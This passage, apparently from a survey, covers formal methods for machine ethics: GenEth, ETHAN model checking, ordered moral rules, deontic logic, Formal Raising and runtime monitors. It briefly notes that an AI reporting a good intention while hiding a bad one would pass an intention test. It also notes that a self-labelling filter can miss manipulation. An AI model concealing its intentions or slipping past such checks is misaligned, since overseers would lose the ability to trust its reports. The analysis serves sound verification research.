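A classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal, comes close to providing the information the test needs. The goal serves as the intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that one effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. In a plan to remove a dead patient's organs and then transplant them, the patient's death is a precondition of the first action and the cure is an effect of the second, so the death is a means. If the programmer writes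 removal and transplant as one action, no later action produces the cure, so the death no longer counts as a means.

A system that learns only to maximise reward has no stated goal of this kind. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose giving such systems explicit goal states and dividing their states into parts, so that a program can tell good effects from bad ones. They consider verification impossible for a complete black box. A neural network can describe its intentions in words, but the test then depends on those descriptions being true. F3b makes this worse, because an agent passes unless the program can prove that it has a bad intention. A system that reports one good aim and hides a bad one satisfies both parts of F3.

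*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a decision's expected harm relative to the AI's internal causal model, by comparing the decision with a baseline that had a harmless outcome. Two systems could make the same decision while only one expects it to hurt somebody. Finding out what a system foresaw therefore requires access to its model as well as its goals.

Courts have to infer intentions from external evidence, and Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a program that tries to do the same in the role of a jury. A man from the bridge is dead on the track. Nobody saw what happened, but a witness places the accused on the bridge. The program calculates the probability of an intentional push from whether the accused was running and whether the bridge was slippery, and returns a guilty verdict only if the probability reaches 95%. New evidence can overturn the verdict. F3b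 could use an intention inferred this way, provided that somebody can supply the probabilities. For a new kind of machine, there may be no past cases from which to estimate them.

Human observers may not judge a machine's intentions reliably. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes people as treating suffering itself as evidence that somebody meant to cause it, even after being told that nobody did. If so, people who label a machine's intentions after an accident will tend to label them as bad, and the third condition will partly repeat the fourth.

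Some recent work gives the doctrine to a system in ordinary language. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains a constitution for a "deontological agent". One article forbids intending harm as a means or an end, and describes merely foreseen harm as "potentially permissible". This avoids the errors and awkward names in the logic programs. But the article doesn't define "means", so the system has to decide whether the man on the loop is used as a means and whether the dying patient may be given morphine.

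## Where encodings come from and how they are checked

Suppose a hospital encodes privacy as a formal rule that its care robot must not reveal anything about a patient who objects. The robot can follow this rule perfectly and still tell a visitor the diagnosis of an unconscious patient, who has never had a chance to object. The rule doesn't capture what the hospital means by privacy. To find such failures, people who understand privacy have to compare what the rule allows with what they would allow. Even if the rule is right, a bug could let the robot answer before it has checked for objections. A mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether the software follows the rule.

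Researchers wrote most of the encodings described so far by hand, starting from a philosophical text. They can also collect verdicts on cases and have a program look for the rule behind them.

### Learning a principle from cases

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that works out a principle in dialogue with an ethicist. They hold that ethicists agree about the right action in many particular cases, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

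GenEth describes an action by a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means the action violates it. In the main example, an automated system has to decide whether to take control of a car from its driver. The first two cases involve the duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy.

| Case | Action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy |
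|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| | leave the driver in control (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| | leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |

GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which gives (0, 0, 2) for the first case and (0, 2, −2) for the second. Subtracting in the opposite order gives (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2). The principle must be true of the first two lists and false of the other two.

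The program starts with a principle that is true of everything and raises its lower bounds until it excludes the wrong answers. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference on a duty, the first case yields $\Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1$. The second case breaks this, because there the better action loses two points on autonomy. GenEth therefore tightens the first clause and adds another:

$$(\Delta\text{lane} \ge -1 \ \wedge\ \Delta\text{autonomy} \ge -1)\ \vee\ \Delta\text{lane} \ge 1$$

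Case 1 satisfies the first clause and Case 2 the second, while the reversed cases satisfy neither.

This technique is inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. Dyoub and colleagues recommend it for ethics partly because it doesn't need huge numbers of examples. It also lets people trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. If an ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add another duty or use a finer scale.

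After six cases and two more duties, to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people, the principle prefers one action to another if any of these clauses is true:

- $\Delta\text{lane} \ge 1$
- $\Delta\text{collision} \ge 1$
- $\Delta\text{harm} \ge 1$
- $\Delta\text{speed} \ge 1$ and $\Delta\text{harm} \ge -1$
- $\Delta\text{lane}$, $\Delta\text{autonomy}$, $\Delta\text{speed}$ and $\Delta\text{harm}$ are all at least $-1$.

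This principle gets all six cases right. But suppose the car can either hit a bale of hay or swerve towards a pedestrian. Hitting the hay might score −1 for preventing collisions (meaning damage to vehicles) and 1 for preventing harm, while swerving might score 1 and −2, with everything else equal. Swerving satisfies the second clause because it is better by two points on collisions, and hitting the hay satisfies the third because it is better by three points on harm. Each action is then preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie. None of the six cases set these two duties against each other, so they gave no evidence that one mattered more. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and adding a case like this one would do so.

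A less visible gap is that the principle's ranking of actions isn't transitive. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, which a robot can use to sort its possible actions. Take three actions that score −1, 0 and 1 for staying in lane and are otherwise the same. The last clause allows a loss of one point, so the first action counts as at least as good as the second, and the second as at least as good as the third. But the first doesn't count as at least as good as the third, because the loss is two points. A sorting routine that compares only neighbours could therefore leave the worst of the three at the top of the list. Another training case could close this gap too, but GenEth's own criterion doesn't reveal it, because it only requires the principle to fit every case entered so far.

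To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains, including medication reminders and search and rescue. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and no majority opposed it on any question. However, 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The questions also covered actions but not scores, so an ethicist could agree with a verdict while rejecting the description that produced it.

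### Rules for a sales chatbot

Companies' codes of conduct contain words like "honesty" and "empathy" but seldom say what these require in a given conversation. Dyoub and colleagues propose that a customer-service chatbot should learn the missing rules. It starts with very few, such as:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_correct(V).
```

A trainer then types in requests and responses and marks whether each response is unethical. The system translates the sentences into predicates, and a learning program revises its rules whenever a new example doesn't fit them.

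| Example | Trainer's verdict | Learned rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | unethical | every answer is unethical |
| 2. The bot gives an answer that has supporting evidence | acceptable | an answer is unethical if it lacks evidence |
| 3. The bot tells customers they will get fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | unchanged |
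| 4. The bot exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | acceptable | an answer is also unethical if it spreads a false belief |

The first rule is far too broad because a single example doesn't force the program to narrow it. The existing rule doesn't cover the new example in the third row, but a second rule appears in the printed account only after the fourth row.

The fourth example causes a more lasting problem. Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot that it may appeal to customers' emotions but may not manipulate them by deliberately making them afraid or sad. The predicate `exploitEmotions` covers both appeals and manipulation. Once the trainer has accepted an answer that exploits emotions, no rule that fits the examples can forbid exploiting emotions in itself, and the chatbot may frighten customers with anything that is true. Somebody would have to add a predicate for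 manipulation and decide which answers it applies to in order to express the difference.

The rule about evidence also lets an unsupported claim pass unless somebody has recorded that it lacks evidence. The experiment was preliminary and used a small set of invented examples. Dyoub and colleagues report no accuracy figures and leave trials in real conversations to later work.

### From ordinary language to logic

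Language models could also help turn a code of conduct into a program. Drechsler and Plump (2026) suggest in *Formal Raising* that a model could translate policy documents into candidate formal properties. Other software would check that the properties are well formed, consistent and not redundant, and human experts would approve the result. Any guarantee would depend only on the approved properties, so nobody would have to rely on the model's confidence in its translation.

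The automatic checks can't tell whether a formula means what the sentence meant. Suppose a policy says, "Do not reveal a patient's data unless the patient consents or a doctor needs it." A model might produce either of these:

```
% version A
forbidden(reveal) :- not consents, not doctor_needs.

% version B
forbidden(reveal) :- not consents.
forbidden(reveal) :- not doctor_needs.
```

Both versions are well formed, consistent and free of redundancy. Version A forbids the disclosure only when both conditions are missing, which matches the policy. Version B forbids it when either is missing, so the robot would refuse to give a patient's data to his daughter even though he had agreed. The two versions give the same verdict when both conditions hold and when neither does, so an expert who tried only those cases would approve either. A useful error rate for such translations would therefore count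 wrong verdicts across many cases, since counting formulas that fail to run would miss mistakes like this one.

The companies that build language models have mostly kept their principles in prose. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both combine firm prohibitions, priorities between competing demands, and values that the model is supposed to weigh using judgement. In the terms used here, they contain rules, values and principles, but no solver can derive a verdict from them.

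One advantage of prose is that it can cover cases for which nobody has defined a predicate. For example, the instruction "do not manipulate people" covers a chatbot that frightens its customers with a true claim. Prose can also give the reasons for a rule, which may help a person or machine apply it to situations its writers did not foresee.

A disadvantage of writing principles in prose is that nobody can compute what they imply. A programmer can use a solver to find the situations in which two formal rules conflict. A conflict between two paragraphs of prose can go unnoticed for years until a case exposes it, and different readers may then resolve it differently. Training also connects the principles only loosely to the model's behavior. Drechsler and Plump point out that Constitutional AI, a method for training models on written principles, uses the principles mainly to generate critiques,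 revisions and preferences from which the model learns. Such training can make a forbidden response very unlikely, but it can't rule one out.

### Checking every choice

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) distinguishes three ways to check whether an agent obeys a formally encoded principle. The first is to describe the whole system by a formula $\psi_S$ and prove that it implies the desired property $\varphi$. The second is to build a simplified model $M$ of the system and have a model checker examine every course of events in it to show that $M \models \varphi$. The third is to apply the same exhaustive search to the program itself.

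The third method avoids a common weakness of the second. Costantini (2024) notes in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* that people usually have to rewrite an agent at least partly by hand in the model checker's language, and that nothing guarantees the new version matches the original.

The best-known application to ethics is ETHAN, a system that Louise Dennis and colleagues presented in 2016. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how it works. Normally the system assumes that its behaviour is ethical, because engineers have tested or verified it beforehand. In an emergency it may need a planner, which is much harder to verify. The planner produces several plans and lists the ethical principles each one affects. A separate agent, built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, then chooses between the plans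 according to an ethical policy.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines $E\varphi$ to mean that the agent considers it unethical to cause $\neg\varphi$ or allow it to happen. It defines a policy as a ranking of these principles by how bad it is to violate them. The policy also includes a principle that is always satisfied, so that violating nothing ranks above violating anything. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the ranking is total, meaning that any two principles can be compared.

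One test case was an unmanned aircraft that had to land in an emergency. Suppose it might have up to three plans: to land in an empty field, on a public road or in a school playground, from least to most unethical. The agent must always choose something, so there are seven possible combinations of available plans. It should choose the field in the four combinations that include it, the road in two and the playground only when nothing else is available. One property to check is:

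$$\text{always}\ \big(\text{choose}(road) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{available}(field)\big)$$

If a programmer had reversed the ranking by mistake, the model checker would return a combination with both the field and the road as a counterexample. With ten plans there are 1,023 combinations, which a computer can check easily but which are too many for most people to check by hand.

Dennis and colleagues verified the general property that the agent chooses a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts this with simpler checks that only classify each choice as ethical or not, which don't help when every option is unethical.

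Model checking can also help show whether an encoding means what its programmers intended. The aircraft's programmers separately wrote down properties describing how they wanted it to behave, for example that it should land on a road only if no field was available. They then checked that their principles and ranking produced this behaviour. An encoding that fails such a check is wrong by its programmers' own standards, but one that passes may still be wrong in situations the properties don't cover.

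### Properties derived from an ordering of moral rules

In *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (2017), Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues object that a verified system from 2015 considered ethics only when the agent was choosing between actions. They wanted properties that apply to an agent's behaviour as a whole. Provers are good at showing that a property always holds, but an agent with conflicting moral rules sometimes has to break one. Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon's method for verifying agents needs properties that are always true, so the conflicts have to be resolved first.

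Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, show how to do this. Each moral rule belongs to a value and says which settings of a variable $V$ are acceptable in which circumstances. Suppose rule 1 allows the settings $S_1$ when $w_1$ is true, rule 2 allows $S_2$ when $w_2$ is true, and the value behind rule 1 has priority. The agent must then always satisfy three properties:

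$$\begin{aligned}
& w_1 \rightarrow V \in S_1\\
& \neg w_1 \rightarrow (w_2 \rightarrow V \in S_2)\\
& (w_1 \wedge w_2 \wedge S_1 \cap S_2 \neq \emptyset) \rightarrow V \in S_1 \cap S_2
\end{aligned}$$

The agent follows the higher rule whenever it applies and the lower rule when the higher one does not apply. If both apply and some setting satisfies both, the agent must choose such a setting.

Their first example is an agent that controls the traffic light on road 1, which crosses road 2. Prudence requires light 1 to be orange or red whenever light 2 is green or orange. Urgency requires light 1 to be green at all times, because road 1 is an important route. With prudence first, the properties reduce to:

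| Light 2 | Light 1 must be |
|---|---|
| green or orange | orange or red |
| red | green |

A prover could establish that an agent always follows this table, and the junction would still be dangerous. Light 1 has to be green while light 2 is red, so it can't turn orange to warn drivers that road 2 is about to open. The two lights must also change at the same instant, so they are never both red to let the junction clear. The fault is in the urgency rule, which requires green at every moment, though the intention was presumably to require only as much green as is safe. Ranking prudence above urgency doesn't help, because the prudence rule doesn't apply while light 2 is red.

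The second example concerns honesty. Agent C can't attend a meeting on the date that A has proposed, and has to give A and B a reason. There are four possible reasons:

1. C is seeing A's wife that day.
2. C is ill.
3. A organises meetings badly.
4. C has had an accident in a car that B lent him.

Reasons 1 and 3 would hurt A, and reason 4 would hurt B. Not hurting people has priority over telling the truth. If C is ill, the third property requires him to say so. If he is seeing A's wife, he must lie to A by giving reason 2 or reason 4. But the same properties require him to tell B about the affair, because reason 1 doesn't hurt B. He would do this every time, even if his designers had proved him correct. The model doesn't represent the possibility that B will pass it on.

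Bonnet and colleagues take the ranking of values as given. They derive the properties but don't present a finished proof that a particular agent satisfies them. They explain that a failed proof is hard to interpret because the properties are in first-order logic. A prover can in principle confirm any formula that follows from a description of the agent, but no method can recognise every formula that doesn't. When the prover finds no proof, the agent may not satisfy the property, or the proof may just be too difficult. Model checkers avoid this problem for finite systems, but the number of states can grow beyond what they can search.

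### Duties over time

Many duties concern a sequence of events. Deontic temporal logics combine the operators for obligation and permission with operators for time. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "at all times" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some later time", the duty to delete recordings of patients could be:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{record} \rightarrow O\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{delete})$$

This formula needs a deadline for deletion to be usable, because without one nobody could ever show that a robot had broken it. However long the robot has kept a recording, it might still delete it later.

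Drechsler and Plump describe two recent systems of this kind. Priya and Rao (2025) use a deontic temporal logic to state requirements such as fairness and explainability. They apply it with an automated theorem prover to loan predictions and to COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Ghosh and Smith (2026) classify the actions in an abstract model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse the result for an unmanned aircraft. Their approach allows for several agents and changing surroundings. In both cases the proof depends on the definitions in the formulas, so a theorem that a loan program is fair, for example, holds only for the chosen definition of fairness.

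Drechsler and Plump's own proposal borrows from the Property Specification Language (PSL), which engineers use to verify computer hardware. One of their examples is meant to require help within a limited time after a robot detects a threat to life:

```
always (life_threat_detected -> next_a[1..2](assistance))
```

In standard PSL, `next_a[1..2]` requires assistance at both of the next two steps, so a robot that helped at the first step and had finished by the second would break the rule as written. A deadline would need `next_e`, which requires assistance at one or more of those steps. Drechsler and Plump call the formula illustrative and say that its exact form depends on the version of PSL.

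### Formal Raising

The proposal's name alludes to Alan Turing's idea of building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. Other researchers have recently argued that language models should acquire values from the start of training instead of afterwards, and they call this "model raising". Drechsler and Plump want to express some of those values as properties that a machine can check, so that the same properties guide training, evaluation and the choice of actions.

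They have built the part that compares actions, which is a short C program. Each property has a priority and may also be "hard", which means it allows no exceptions as long as some action complies with it. The program counts how many properties each action violates at each priority level. Like the Additive Model in Badea's MARS, it then compares the counts from the top level down and stops at the first difference, choosing the action with fewer violations there.

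When a killer asks where his victim is, telling the truth violates the protection of life, at level 100, and lying violates truthfulness, at level 50. The program chooses the lie and records it as a violation, so the rule about lying needs no exception. If two actions violate the same properties, the program reports that it can't decide, and a person can step in. Unlike GenEth's principle, this comparison can always sort a list of actions consistently, because actions tie only if their counts are identical.

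The counts are of properties, not people, which has odd results. For example, a robot might have to choose between lying to a gunman, which sends him towards a single guard, and telling him the truth, which sends him into a hall with a hundred people.

| Level | Property | Lie, endangering one | Truth, endangering a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | protection of life | violated | violated |
| 90 | avoiding serious harm | violated | violated |
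| 50 | truthfulness | violated | satisfied |

The two actions are equal until level 50, where telling the truth ranks higher, so the robot sends the gunman into the hall. Drechsler and Plump say that their scheme is deliberately simple and that later versions could include thresholds or amounts of risk.

The hard rule in their example is non-discrimination, and the program checks hard rules before priorities. Suppose a robot can call either a fast ambulance service that illegally favours certain nationalities or a fair one that will arrive too late to save the patient. The program calls the fair one. This follows from the stated design, but a reader who sees "protection of life" at the top of the list with a priority of 100 might expect the opposite. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rule only with a case where discriminating would avoid a minor inconvenience.

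The program is evidence that a small, readable piece of code can apply such a ranking and explain its choices. Its inputs are labels, such as `deliberate_lie` and `endanger_human_life`, that a programmer has already set to true or false. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the hardest part of their manipulation example, telling misleading emotional pressure from honest advice, happens before the program starts. They report worked examples for the C code but no proof about it.

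The work on raising is still only a plan. The properties could be used to generate training examples, add penalties during learning or filter a model's proposed actions. These uses would give very different assurances. A network trained on correctly labelled examples may still break the rules on a new input, and Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. A filter could give a guarantee about the labels if the model cannot act without passing through it. But if the same model also supplies the labels, a manipulative message can pass the filter because the model fails to recognise it as manipulative.

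### Perception, learning and open environments

None of these methods proves that the agent's description of the world is true.

| Method | What a successful check establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues' model checking | For all the combinations of plans examined, the agent violates a principle only if every alternative is worse | The list of plans, the principles attached to each, and the ranking |
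| Bonnet and colleagues' properties, once proved | The agent's variables always stay within the sets that the ordered rules allow | That the variables match the world, that the sets are right, and the ranking |
| Drechsler and Plump's comparison | The chosen action has the best record of violations among those compared | The labels, the priorities, and that the list includes a good action |

Suppose the aircraft's camera looks at 1,000 fields, of which 100 contain people. It recognises every empty field but misses the people in 5% of the occupied ones. It labels 905 fields as empty, and five of these have people in them. About one landing in 181 will be in an occupied field, even though the agent has obeyed its policy every time and the proof about its choices is still correct. Engineers can measure the camera's error rate and combine it with the proof, but the measured rate holds only under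 similar conditions.

Costantini argues that checks before deployment are not enough for agents that revise their beliefs and goals, or for open systems that other agents can join and leave. A proof may not apply to rules the agent learns later, and repeating the proof after every change can be difficult or impossible. Testing is also limited, because testers can hardly identify every critical scenario in advance.

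She proposes that agents also check themselves while they run. A designer specifies which events trigger a check, what property must then hold and over what interval, which later events cancel the check, and what the agent should do if the property fails. For example, after a robot has given a patient a drug, the property might be that it gives no second dose for six hours. A doctor's order for another dose would cancel the check, and the remedy for a violation might be to alert a nurse. Such a monitor examines only the events that happen, so it can work where there are too many possible futures for a model checker.

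A monitor can show only that no violation has occurred so far, and only if it observes the right events. If a nurse gives the second dose by hand and doesn't record it, the monitor reports no violation. For some duties, detecting a violation afterwards is too late. A robot can't make a visitor forget a diagnosis it has revealed, so the check has to come before the robot speaks. Costantini cites the view that the biggest obstacle to monitoring systems in practice is specifying what to monitor, so the designer still has to ask whether the formula expresses what people mean.
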